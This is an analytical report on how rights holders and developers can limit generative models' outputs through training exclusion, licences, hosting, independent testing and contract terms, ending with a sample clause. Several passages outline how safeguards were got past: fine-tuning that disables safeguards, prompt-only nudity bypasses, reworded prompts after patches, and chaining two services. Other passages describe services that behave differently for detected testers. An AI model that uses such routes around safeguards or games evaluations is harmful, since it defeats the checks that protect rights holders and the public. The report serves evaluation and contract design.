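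The 10,000 steps are therefore a poor estimate of how much training it would take to make the model recite a single book. They cover 300 million tokens, equivalent to reading a 100,000-token novel 3,000 times. Someone who wanted the model to recite that novel would train it on the novel alone, and would presumably succeed much sooner.

Excluding material from training also can't stop a model from using what somebody puts in the prompt. The filtered models answered biology questions well when the relevant passage came with the question. Adding a second defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of the subject, prevented this until the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. No defence they tested withstood that combination. For an image model, the equivalent of the passage is an uploaded photograph of the actor.

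Excluding material from training also doesn't seem to work for tendencies such as toxicity, as opposed to precise knowledge. The unwanted uses Disney lists for its characters are probably closer to tendencies. A model trained on nothing about films in which Mickey Mouse starts a fight can still draw him starting one, because it has learned what Mickey and a fight look like.

Casper and colleagues add that filtering whole fields of science has worked better than filtering niche topics, and a single actor or novel is a very niche topic. Exclusion is still worthwhile because, if the delivered model can't produce an actor's face, a customer who wants it must supply it himself, which is much harder to explain away as an accident.

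### What licences for open weights forbid

When a developer publishes weights, the licence is usually its only agreement with the people who use them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out in 2022 under a licence from the OpenRAIL family, short for Open and Responsible AI Licences. The licence lets people use, change and sell the model, but forbids a list of uses that includes breaking the law, exploiting children, harassing or defaming people, and spreading falsehoods to harm someone. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must impose the same restrictions. The list doesn't mention actors' likenesses or studios' characters, so a rights holder would have to show that a picture broke the law or fell under another forbidden use.

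That licence also reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely, which means little when the model is running on a disconnected computer.

Other licences vary widely. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 comes with a policy that bans violating other people's rights and impersonating anyone without consent, which is closer to what an entertainment contract needs. The licence for FLUX.1 [dev] forbids commercial use of the model without a separate agreement. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that puts no limits on what the model may produce. The terms alone do not establish whether a court would enforce any of these restrictions.

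Breaches are hard to notice. The easiest to find are public, such as an altered model on a sharing site. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. When a customer uses a model privately, the developer can't see anything until a picture or text appears somewhere, and even then the rights holder must work out which model made it. An actor's face in an anonymous video could have come from any of dozens of models under different licences.

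A developer with a few known customers can give each one a slightly different copy of the weights, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. The contract can also give the developer a right to inspect the customer's systems. Further training or compression may erase the differences between copies, and Casper and colleagues list how to trace models among the field's open problems.

### Between hosting and delivery

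Customers often want the weights for reasons unrelated to excluded content. A studio may not want an unreleased script on somebody else's server, or may need the model to keep working if the developer goes out of business. Two intermediate arrangements meet some of these needs.

With a private hosted model, the developer runs a separate copy for one customer. The filters stay in place, but a customer who cares about secrecy may refuse to let the developer keep logs, and the developer will struggle to spot repeated attempts without them. If the customer can fine-tune the model through the service, the developer should test the outputs again after each round, even if it screens the training examples. Hossain and colleagues note that people can design examples that pass the screening and still weaken the safeguards.

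With locked hardware, the developer installs the model on the customer's premises in encrypted form. Some processors can keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs and produce a signed statement of which software they have loaded. The developer's server releases the key to the weights only if that statement matches an approved version that includes the output classifier. The customer can then use the model but can't copy it, retrain it or remove the classifier, as long as the hardware's protection isn't broken. Researchers with physical access to such processors have repeatedly extracted secrets from them, and a customer who keeps the machine on its premises has the same access.

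| Arrangement | Filters | Logs | Retraining by the customer | Withdrawing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hosted service | Developer runs them | Developer keeps them | Only if the developer offers it | Immediate |
| Private hosted model | Developer runs them | Depends on the contract | Only if the developer offers it | Immediate |
| Locked hardware | Run beside the model while the lock holds | Only if the machine reports back | Impossible while the lock holds | When the key expires |
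| Delivered weights | Customer can remove them | Customer's own, if any | Unrestricted in practice | Depends on the customer deleting every copy |

If an exclusion must hold against the customer itself, private hosting is safer than locked hardware, because a customer who breaks the lock once has the weights. Hosting also lets the developer see what people try to do with the model before deciding whether to hand over the weights, which it can't reliably take back.

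## How well deployed services have kept to their limits

A developer that hosts its own model can filter every request and fix a weak safeguard soon after hearing of it, but outside tests in 2026 found that hosted services still let through a good deal of what their developers meant to block. Most of the limits tested were company policies, which a developer can change whenever it likes, or legal demands, such as a letter telling a developer to stop producing a studio's characters. Contractual limits agreed with rights holders have been tested much less. OpenAI's agreement with Disney ended before Disney's characters reached users, and ByteDance and the Hollywood studios' trade body have not published the details of theirs.

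### Likenesses on Sora 2

OpenAI launched the Sora 2 app on 30 September 2025. Its policy allowed living people to appear in videos only after they had consented through the cameo feature. Bryan Cranston had not consented, but users made videos with his face and voice, and he took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union and talent agencies, in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its controls for people who had not opted in.

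The videos of Martin Luther King Jr. broke no company rule, because OpenAI's policy let users depict historical figures, but some were grossly disrespectful. After King's estate objected, OpenAI announced on 16 October that it had paused videos of him and that representatives of other historical figures could ask for the same.

Only the Cranston case is evidence about the technology, because OpenAI had a rule there and its safeguards failed to enforce it. In King's case, the rule itself was the problem. Neither case gives a failure rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people tried to make such videos and failed.

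### ByteDance and Seedance

In February 2026 the Motion Picture Association sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter about its video model, Seedance 2.0. *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026) connects the letter to a fake fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. Disney and other studios also feared that ByteDance's models would generate their characters without permission, according to the Taiwanese news report *生成電影角色引發版權疑慮 字節跳動與好萊塢現達成AI著作權協議* (ETtoday, 2026). At this stage the limit was only a legal demand, and an awkward one, because the studios own films and characters but generally not the actors' faces.

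ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. A study in August found that it blocked attempts to use the studios' property, including the Cruise and Pitt deepfakes, according to PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*. On 17 August ByteDance and the association announced a memorandum of understanding on safeguards for Seedance and Seedream, ByteDance's image model. It covers the models' use in TikTok and in two ByteDance editing and generation apps, CapCut and Dreamina.

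The new model came out before the memorandum, so the memorandum alone can't explain the improvement. The association's chairman, Charles Rivkin, described several months of work with ByteDance on putting safeguards in place, which suggests that the letter and the talks led to most of the improvement. The memorandum may matter more for later versions, but Knapp notes that the parties did not share specific details, so outsiders can't tell whether ByteDance promised a result, such as no recognisable characters, or only to try. Many memoranda of understanding are not legally binding, and it isn't clear whether this one is.

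Seedance 2.5 also gives users many more ways to supply a likeness themselves. One request can include up to 30 images, ten video clips and ten audio clips, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Suppose a filter checks each file separately and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one file in an innocent request with all 50 is

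1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

A developer would find it hard to keep such a filter strict, and the August result doesn't establish how well Seedance 2.5 handles uploaded likenesses.

### Fifteen models compared

VN.ai, a start-up that sells checks for copyright infringement by generative models, published its first quarterly comparison in October 2026. All 15 popular models it tested produced a protected character at least once without the user naming the character, according to Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian news report. The models included Seedance 2.5 and Google's Nano Banana, though Seedance had improved markedly since the studios' demands.

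A finding of "at least once" applies the worst-case standard, and a long enough test will fail almost any model by that standard. Suppose each of the 15 models failed on only one prompt in 100. With 500 independent prompts per model, the chance of catching all 15 would be

(1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰)¹⁵ ≈ 91 per cent.

The result is strong evidence against any promise that a service "will not generate" a character, but it doesn't show whether the service fails on one prompt in 100 or one in two.

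VN.ai also measured what it calls brand safety, or whether a model puts a well-known character in an unsuitable setting such as a violent scene. Midjourney v8.1, which reproduced studio characters more often than any other model, did this for 37 per cent of text prompts. MiniMax H3, a Chinese video model, did it in 55 per cent of tests that started from an image.

These figures are relevant to rules like Disney's unpublished appendix of unwanted uses, but they don't show that MiniMax H3 is worse than Midjourney. A model given a picture of the character only has to add the unsuitable scene, whereas a model given only a text prompt has to produce the character as well. The percentages also depend on what the prompts asked for. A 37 per cent rate on requests for violent scenes would mean that Midjourney blocked or avoided most of them, while the same rate on innocent requests would be alarming.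 With 100 prompts per model, either figure could be off by about ten percentage points by chance.

Neither Midjourney nor MiniMax was breaking a licence. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and the parties were still arguing over the scope of the case in August 2026, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The studios' September 2025 complaint against MiniMax alleges that the company ignored requests to add safeguards that other platforms use, according to The Decoder's *Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sue Minimax*. VN.ai's founder, Nelson Chu, attributes such behaviour to famous characters attracting paying users.

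Chu's company also has an interest in the results, since high failure rates help it sell its checks. This hardly affects the finding that every model failed, because anyone can recognise Batman in a picture. But it is a greater concern for the percentages, which depend on VN.ai's choice of prompts and its judgement of what is unsuitable, and a studio might judge differently.

### Election images

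In spring 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, asked six image generators for fake election material, and it repeated the prompts in October. Comparing the two rounds helps show whether safeguards last. Any limits on such images were company policy, and the policies varied. According to a reply the testers received from xAI's chatbot Grok, its list of forbidden activities did not mention election disinformation, but a chatbot's account of its own rules isn't reliable.

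In the spring all six produced convincing fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes fakes of a person stuffing postal ballots into a drop box and of a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that the October test found real improvement only at OpenAI. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring, but by October it consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons.

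OpenAI also closed a gap between two versions of ChatGPT. In the spring, the slower, more deliberative version declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo but offered one watermarked as fictional. It refused to remove the watermark, but the fast version removed it. A rights holder who had tested only the slower version then would have overestimated the service's compliance. In October, the fast version drew a cartoon of the memo, and the slower one refused the request.

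Replacing a realistic picture with a cartoon works against election fakes because few people would mistake a cartoon for evidence. It would be much less useful under an entertainment contract, because a cartoon can still show a restricted character such as Mickey Mouse.

According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), two of the other services made it easier to create convincing fakes, and the rest changed little. Google's Gemini produced more realistic images than before and no longer added a visible watermark, though it still added an invisible one. Meta AI generated a fake executive order on postal voting, which it had refused to do in April, though some of the text was garbled.

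The Meta result is weaker evidence of decline than it looks. A model that refuses a prompt half the time has a 25 per cent chance of refusing it in the first round and complying in the second, even if nothing has changed. Repeating each prompt many times in both rounds would distinguish a real change from random variation.

Gemini's result raises a different problem. If testers count convincing fakes, a model that draws better will score worse with the same safeguards. A developer can likewise breach a limit on actors' faces just by improving its model, because a prompt that once produced a likeness too poor for a recogniser to flag may now produce one that anybody would recognise.

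Partial refusals created another weakness. When testers asked Runway, a video and image service, for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, it drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. When they gave that picture to Gemini, it put the ballots back. Ahmed concludes that an outright refusal is sometimes better. A rights holder's contract with a single developer is limited in a similar way, because a user can take a picture that complies with the contract and alter it against the rights holder's wishes on a second service, whose developer may have promised nothing.

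Such a chain makes it important to know which service produced a picture, but most of the chatbots failed to recognise AI-generated images, even their own. They failed again after a California law began to require large developers to offer free detection tools. A rights holder who finds an infringing picture therefore can't rely on a chatbot to identify it as AI-generated, let alone trace its source.

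Another test in the same month, by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, was much less favourable to OpenAI. *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80 per cent of cases. Both results could be right. The Brennan Center's examples mostly concern ballots and official documents, whereas NewsGuard's prompts concerned individual candidates, and the two may not have tested the same version of the model. A safeguard that works on one set of prompts may do little on a similar set, even when the same company policy covers both.

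Earlier tests also found that services did not fully enforce the policies they announced. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tried 40 prompts about the American presidential election on four image generators, including Midjourney, and got election disinformation in 41 per cent of cases. Later that year, *Fake Image Factories II* (2024) found that Midjourney kept generating misleading images of American and European politicians despite a new policy against election disinformation.

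### Sexual and violent images

Safeguards against sexual images are a useful comparison because developers have worked on them for years and face public anger when the safeguards fail. In October 2026, security researchers at White Circle reported getting recent image models from OpenAI and Google to produce nudity that the companies' filters should have blocked. The method needed only prompts and worked fairly consistently, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). Kern (2026) reports in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that newer models were apparently more vulnerable than older ones.

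These limits were company policy, though both companies had also publicly committed to preventing sexual images of people who had not consented. The test concerned determined users rather than ordinary ones, but it shows that months of public use and a newer model don't necessarily make a safeguard stronger.

Safeguards added in response to a complaint can block the reported prompts while other prompts still produce the same content. In an earlier case, in June 2026, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported that small changes to a widely known prompt made ChatGPT generate sexualised and violent images. After the BBC took up the story, OpenAI added safeguards, which it accurately described as protection against this type of request. But Mindgard's researchers then found other ways to get such images, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення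 без прямих вказівок* (2026).

OpenAI and Google have had difficulty filtering nudity, despite having far more experience with that than with filtering ten thousand faces. This is a bad sign for a smaller developer with a long list of excluded actors, even if a single likeness is easier to block than nudity.

### What pressure changed

The table compares the pressure on each service with what followed.

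| Service and content | Source of the limit | Pressure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2, living people | Company policy | Complaints from an actor and his union | OpenAI tightened its controls |
| Seedance, studio property | Legal demand, then a memorandum | Letter and months of talks | Marked improvement, but some characters still appeared |
| Midjourney and MiniMax, studio characters | Legal demand | Lawsuits | High failure rates in October 2026 |
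| ChatGPT, election images | Company policy | Outside tests | Cartoons replaced realistic fakes |
| Gemini and Meta AI, election images | Company policy | Outside tests | Convincing fakes became easier to make |
| ChatGPT, sexual and violent images | Company policy | Researchers' findings and press coverage | OpenAI added safeguards, and the researchers got past them |

Complaints seem to have worked best when the developer wanted something from the people complaining. OpenAI announced its agreement with Disney less than two months after the statement with Cranston, and ByteDance has a large entertainment business in the United States to protect. Midjourney and MiniMax, by contrast, had high failure rates after more than a year of litigation. This doesn't prove that lawsuits are useless, because studios are most likely to sue companies that have already refused to cooperate, and a court order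 or settlement could still change what Midjourney and MiniMax do.

It is also hard to know what caused the improvements. Seedance 2.5 was a new model as well as the product of months of talks, and nobody can test what ByteDance would have released without the letter. The Brennan Center's results don't show that its spring test led OpenAI to change anything. Google and Meta were in the same test, and their services got worse.

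An improvement in one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, and each new version has to be tested to show whether the limit still holds. Seedance and ChatGPT's election safeguards got better between tests, while Gemini's got worse and White Circle found newer image models easier to get past. A filter tuned to one model's pictures may miss those of its successor, which can draw better and follow more complicated instructions.

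Indirect prompts remained a problem even where developers had responded to complaints. In 2025, *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?* found that models including DALL-E 3 and Sora drew characters resembling those of Marvel and Nintendo from either a name or a description. Hoag and colleagues' tests in March 2026 suggested that filters still relied heavily on names. Seven months later, all 15 models in VN.ai's test failed at least once on indirect prompts, which is consistent with the earlier findings but doesn't provide a failure rate to compare.

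The pattern is probably due in part to how complaints are handled. A rights holder complains about an actor or character, and the quickest response is to block that name. If the rights holder then checks by typing the name again, the service will pass, even if a description still produces the same face.

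## Writing contract terms that the technology can support

A contract can require more than blocking a name, but the developer must be able to keep the promise and the rights holder must be able to check it. The developer can promise an outcome ("the model will not produce X"), a failure rate below a set limit in a specified test, or specific safeguards with a duty to fix failures.

| Promise | What a developer can honestly sign | What the rights holder gains | Who bears the remaining risk |
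|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A promise to pay if X appears, up to a cap | Payment without having to prove carelessness | The developer, up to the cap |
| Measured rate | A rate it has already met in the agreed test, with some margin | A figure that both sides can check | The rights holder, for failures below the limit or outside the test |
| Measures and repair | Safeguards it already runs and deadlines its staff can meet | Quicker repairs and some knowledge of the safeguards | The rights holder, unless the developer skips a measure or misses a deadline |

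No test can prove that a model will never produce X, so a developer can honestly promise that it won't only if both sides treat the promise as a kind of insurance. The expected cost per request is the failure rate multiplied by the damages for each failure. If damages are $5,000 and one request in 10,000 fails, the expected cost is 50 cents per request, which is probably more than the service charges for a picture. If one request in ten million fails, it is a twentieth of a cent.

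The three forms differ most when something unexpected goes wrong. Suppose a new kind of indirect prompt starts producing an excluded actor's face. Under an outcome promise, the developer pays from the first picture. Under a measured rate, it owes nothing until the next test, and then only if the test includes such prompts. Under a duty to repair, it must fix the problem after hearing of it but pays nothing for the earlier pictures.

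### Who should pay for failures

Rights holders have a good argument for strict outcome terms. The developer chooses the training data, the filters and the account limits, and only the developer can see how often they fail, while a studio can do little except complain. Legal economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider". If that party has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to act whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

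Suppose a service produces 1,000 breaches a year, each causing $5,000 of harm, and a better classifier would prevent 900 of them for $2 million. Buying the classifier would cut a developer's payments by $4.5 million if it pays for the harm, but would save it nothing if it has promised only to maintain its existing safeguards, so it would have little reason to buy. The studio could offer to pay for the classifier itself, but it would first need to know the failure rate.

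Developers can reply that they don't control their users, and that a rights holder could manufacture breaches. If every picture of an actor earns the rights holder $5,000, it is worth paying someone to make thousands of attempts. Strict terms also encourage overblocking, because a developer that pays for every missed likeness but nothing for a wrongly refused request will refuse legitimate requests, including those for licensed characters who look like the excluded actor.

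These objections are better reasons to limit strict liability than to abandon it. The contract can cap the damages, exclude pictures made by the rights holder's own testers and set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. A harder problem is that the developer pays only for breaches that somebody discovers, so strict liability also gives it a reason to keep poor records unless the contract requires logs.

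### The lyrics agreement

In its agreement with music publishers on song lyrics, Anthropic promises to maintain guardrails and fix problems with them. Eight publishers sued in October 2023, listing 500 songs, and later asked the court, among other things, to make Anthropic maintain its guardrails while the case continued. Anthropic agreed to that part, and the judge signed the terms on 2 January 2025. The full text is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025).

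Under the order, Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails on current products and apply consistent ones to the text going into and out of new models. It may change them if the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails". But the order doesn't describe the guardrails or give a figure for how well they worked, so the two sides could easily disagree about whether a change was material. If the guardrails had stopped 95 per cent of attempts to get lyrics and a new version stopped 93 per cent, Anthropic could call that a drop of two points, while the publishers could call it a 40 per cent rise in successful attempts, from 5 per cent to 7 per cent.

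The publishers can report lyrics that Claude reproduces in whole or in part, as well as derivative works, which a program that looks for matching words could miss. Anthropic must then investigate and reply in writing, either saying when and how it will address the problem or stating clearly that it won't. It has therefore not promised to fix the problem, and its only deadline is to respond "expeditiously". If the publishers dislike the answer, they can ask the judge to intervene quickly, which gives them a stronger position than most companies would have under a private contract with the same wording.

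The judge denied the part of the publishers' request covered by the agreement as moot because the parties had settled it, but she kept the power to enforce the terms. The law firm Pillsbury described the agreement as a partial injunction, though it was not strictly one.

The agreement suited both sides, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Anthropic admitted nothing, and the publishers kept their demand that it stop training on their lyrics. The dispute over Claude's answers continued despite the guardrails. In October 2025 the court let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic had knowingly allowed Claude to output lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

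### Licences for music models

Record companies have also tried to control where songs go after a model has made them. In October 2025 Universal Music Group, the largest music company, settled its lawsuit against the song generator Udio and agreed to license a new service. Universal announced that until the service was ready, users' songs would stay inside a "walled garden", with added fingerprinting and filtering. In *A New Era of Music*, Udio's chief executive, Sanchez, told users that downloads would stop that day. They later got 48 hours to retrieve their earlier songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’* (2026).

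A developer can honestly promise to offer no downloads, because it fully controls that function and anyone with an account can check. It can't guarantee that no song will ever leave the platform, because a user can record the sound as it plays. In July 2026 BuyDRM, a content-security company, announced that Udio had chosen its digital rights management service, which encrypts a stream so that only approved software can play it (Advanced Television, *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform*, 2026). That makes the files harder to copy but doesn't prevent users from recording the sound.

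Warner Music Group accepted looser terms from Suno, a rival service, in November 2025. Suno's *A new chapter in music creation* said that only paying users would be able to download songs, with monthly caps, while Suno's professional editing tool would keep unlimited downloads. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* quotes the original announcement that songs made on the free tier would not be downloadable at all. When the caps began on 3 September 2026, free users were allowed seven downloads for life, and the two paid plans allowed 20 and 60 a month, according to Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service*.

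Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* argues that caps make it harder for bad actors to export music in bulk. That is true of a single account. But Suno had more than two million paying subscribers by February, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), so even the lower cap would allow 40 million downloads a month across the service. Users can also buy extra downloads, which is why Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno’s BMG licensing deal, download caps, watermarks* compares the cap to a toll.

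Universal and Suno have argued publicly about which approach is better. Universal's Michael Nash says that songs derived from an artist's work would compete with the artist on other platforms. Paul Sinclair of Suno answers that closed systems would have prevented streaming as we know it. The walled garden helps enforcement because the developer can delete a song after a complaint. Once a user has downloaded a song, Suno can only help other platforms recognise it, which is one purpose of its promised watermarks and fingerprints.

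The limits on what Suno's models generate are less precise. Warner's artists must opt in before users can create with their names, likenesses or voices. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios that the company also blocks people from directly prompting for a song in the likeness of a known artist or song. This may not stop indirect prompts, and Suno's public statements don't include a failure rate for either kind.

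Suno has been firmer about its own conduct. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno retired its older models on 9 September 2026, when it released the v6 family, and that Brody said v6 was trained from scratch without data from Universal or Sony. Those two companies are suing Suno over how it trained the older models. The older models may still influence v6, because Suno also used what it had learned from them about users' preferences. A clause that forbids any use of a catalogue in training should therefore cover ratings of songs generated by an earlier model trained on that catalogue.

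### Consent terms for performers

Performers' unions have mostly negotiated with the studios and game companies that use the models, not with the models' developers. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television agreement required producers to get an actor's consent to a digital replica, based on a reasonably specific description of how the replica would be used. Producers also needed an actor's consent for an invented performer if they used the actor's name and a facial feature in a prompt and the result had that recognisable feature.

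That rule tests both the output and the prompt, so it doesn't penalise producers for chance resemblances. But it doesn't seem to cover a producer who gets the same face by describing the actor without naming her.

SAG-AFTRA's 2025 agreement for video games lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. A company that generates voices on its own servers can comply by switching a voice off. Complying would be much harder if the company had already shipped the voice model inside a game on millions of consoles.

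Producers can honestly sign terms like these because they mostly cover the producers' own decisions. The terms give an actor control over how her employer uses her face, but don't protect her from strangers who generate it on a public service.

### Passing the limits on to users

Developers try to shift some of the risk to users through their terms of service. On 14 July 2026 xAI sued a user of its Grok chatbot in a federal court in Texas, accusing him of breaching its terms by using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images of children and adults. Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, reports that the company asked the court to declare him in breach and award damages. According to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), xAI also wants him permanently barred from the platform,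 and the suit appears to be the first by an AI company over its own system's output.

The complaint alleges that the man opened several accounts under false identities and kept changing his prompts after Grok refused them. He has not publicly responded. xAI also told the court that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026, which suggests that it relies heavily on suspensions. If the allegations are true, a user can get around such measures by opening new accounts and continuing to try.

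A developer that signs an outcome promise can't count on recovering its losses by suing users. Police had already arrested the man xAI sued, but a user who makes one picture of a film star from a throwaway account would be harder to find, and the damages might not cover the legal fees.

The terms may also be legally unenforceable. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that developers probably own no copyright in their models' weights or outputs. A copyright licence depends on the owner's right to forbid copying, so without copyright a developer must rely on ordinary contract law. American copyright law can override a state-law contract claim that would in effect create a private copyright, and courts in different parts of the country disagree about when it does.

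Terms about copying are the most vulnerable to that argument. Midjourney's terms once warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone else's intellectual property and cost the company money, it would collect that money from them. Henderson and Lemley think it would be odd if a company could sue its users in contract for infringing a third party's rights. A rule against drawing a studio's characters looks similar. The rule in xAI's case has much less to do with copying, so a win for xAI would be weak evidence that a court would enforce a rule against drawing Mickey Mouse. The studio could still sue the user directly, because its copyright applies to everyone.

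A contract, however, binds only those who agreed to it. If a user posts a picture and a stranger reuses it, the developer has no contract with the stranger. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over such terms. xAI has since sued over such terms, but the suit doesn't resolve their legal objections. They accept that some narrow rules against harmful uses may survive a challenge, and point out that a developer that hosts its model can revoke a user's access without going to court.

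Even an enforceable term is useless if the user never agreed to it. In October 2026 a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up page hadn't given a subscriber reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. The notice was at the bottom of the screen, below the sign-up buttons, and the page didn't ask users to acknowledge it, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). Another judge had reached the same conclusion in August, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

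Both rulings concerned where or how a dispute would be heard, not what users may generate. KQED reports an argument for xAI's side that three judges in the same district have enforced a similar clause in the terms of the social network X. But the rulings' reasoning about notice could also apply to a rule on excluded content. A rights holder can reduce this risk by requiring the developer to make every user tick a box accepting the rules.

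Under xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses, a customer must have legally enforceable terms with its own users that protect xAI at least as well as xAI's terms do. xAI may also monitor use and block particular inputs or outputs without notice. These powers are probably more useful to xAI than the contractual promises, because it can use them immediately.

### Use limits in defence contracts

The same choice between wording and technical controls arose in American defence contracts in early 2026. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Department of War would contract only with companies that accepted any lawful use, and that Anthropic could not agree to those terms.

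OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within days. OpenAI said the contract allowed all lawful purposes but protected similar limits through both technical controls and wording. OpenAI would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software, including classifiers, and keep security-cleared employees involved. It argued that this was safer than relying mainly on usage policies. It soon added wording against the intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, so it evidently did not think technical controls could replace clear terms.

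Because OpenAI hosts the model, it can respond to a breach by blocking a request or withdrawing the service. But a classifier has access only to requests and answers, not to the operation they serve. An analyst might summarise the same messages under a valid warrant or as part of unlawful surveillance, and the text may not show which. Cloud-only delivery more reliably prevents the model's use in weapons that must work without a connection, though it wouldn't by itself rule out its use in connected ones.

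The dispute shows that a buyer may object to the wording of a limit while accepting controls that the developer runs. It doesn't show how much cloud hosting strengthens a limit, because Anthropic also supplied its models through the cloud. A film studio could face the reverse problem if a developer offered it generous wording but no right to inspect the controls.

### A sample clause

The following clause would exclude one actor's likeness from a hosted image service. It combines a measured rate with a duty to repair, and the developer owes damages for individual pictures if it misses a repair deadline. The numbers are examples, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording.

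1. A picture shows the actor if at least three members of a five-person panel recognise her in it. A named version of a face-recognition program and a named vision-language model choose which pictures the panel sees, using agreed reference photographs and cut-offs. Together they must flag at least 95 per cent of 300 known likenesses, including drawings and partial views.
2. The tester generates 48,000 pictures from a random sample of recent user requests, with personal details removed. No more than one may show the actor. The tester also uses 1,000 ordinary prompts, half naming the actor and half describing her or her roles. No more than five of those pictures may show her.
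3. The tester tries 50 adversarial methods, with 100 attempts each, using only the access that users have. No more than 25 attempts may succeed in total, and no more than five with any one method.
4. The service must fulfil at least 95 per cent of 1,000 permitted requests, including requests for people and characters who look like the actor.
5. Both parties choose the tester, who reports to both. The tester uses undisclosed accounts for the ordinary tests and, for the adversarial tests, accounts that the developer will not suspend.
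6. The developer must pass the tests before it releases a new model, after any change to the model or its safeguards, and at least every three months. The tester uses new prompts each time.
7. The developer must block a reported failure within 24 hours. Within ten working days, it must show the tester that 200 reworded versions also fail, or switch off the affected feature.
8. For 90 days, the developer keeps each prompt, the model version, the filters' decisions and a fingerprint of the picture. The tester may inspect these logs, but the rights holder receives only the results.
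9. The developer pays $250,000 for each failed test of a released model and $10,000 for each day that a repair is late. If it misses a repair deadline, it also pays $5,000 for each picture of the actor that the service then produces and a user publishes. The annual cap is $5 million, except where the developer conceals a failure. Pictures that the rights holder or its agents generate don't count.

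At most one failure in 48,000 pictures supports a claimed failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The clause allows one failure so that a good service is less likely to fail the test through bad luck. A service with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would pass about 92 per cent of the time. It would pass only 74 per cent of the time if the test used 30,000 pictures and allowed no failures.

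The separate limit for each adversarial method prevents a misleading average. Without it, a method that succeeded 25 times in 100 could pass if the other 49 methods all failed. The 1,000 ordinary prompts about the actor also help prevent a misleading average, because most of the 48,000 user requests have nothing to do with her.

A large service could afford the tests. To protect 200 actors, the tester could check the same 48,000 general pictures for all of them and generate 7,000 more for each actor, for a total of about 1.45 million. At four cents a picture, a full test would cost about $58,000. The panel and the adversarial testers would probably cost much more. A small developer might have to accept fewer protected people, smaller samples or a higher permitted rate.

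The clause works only while the developer hosts the model. A customer that receives the weights would have to make its own promises about use and inspection.

### How each side could game it

A developer could tune its filters to the last test's prompts without improving much else. New prompts help, but a tester who only slightly varies the old ones will still overestimate the safeguards. The tester should leave some methods out of the report, unless the developer needs them to fix a problem.

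The developer could also detect the test and apply stricter filters to accounts that behave like a tester's, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions during laboratory tests. Testing from undisclosed accounts makes this harder. The tester can also rerun a sample of prompts from the logs and check whether the service handles them as it did for the original users.

A developer could train its model against the named recogniser, so that it produces pictures in which people recognise the actor but which the programs don't flag for the panel. Checking the programs on the 300 known likenesses would not reveal this if those pictures came from a source other than that model. The tester should show the panel some unflagged pictures from the prompts most likely to produce the actor, and sometimes use a second recogniser that the developer doesn't know about.

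The parties may disagree about what counts as a "change", because a developer may adjust its filters several times a day and can't rerun every test each time. The contract could require only a short test for small adjustments and a full test for new models. A developer might then divide a large change into many small ones to avoid the full test, which is one reason for the test every three months.

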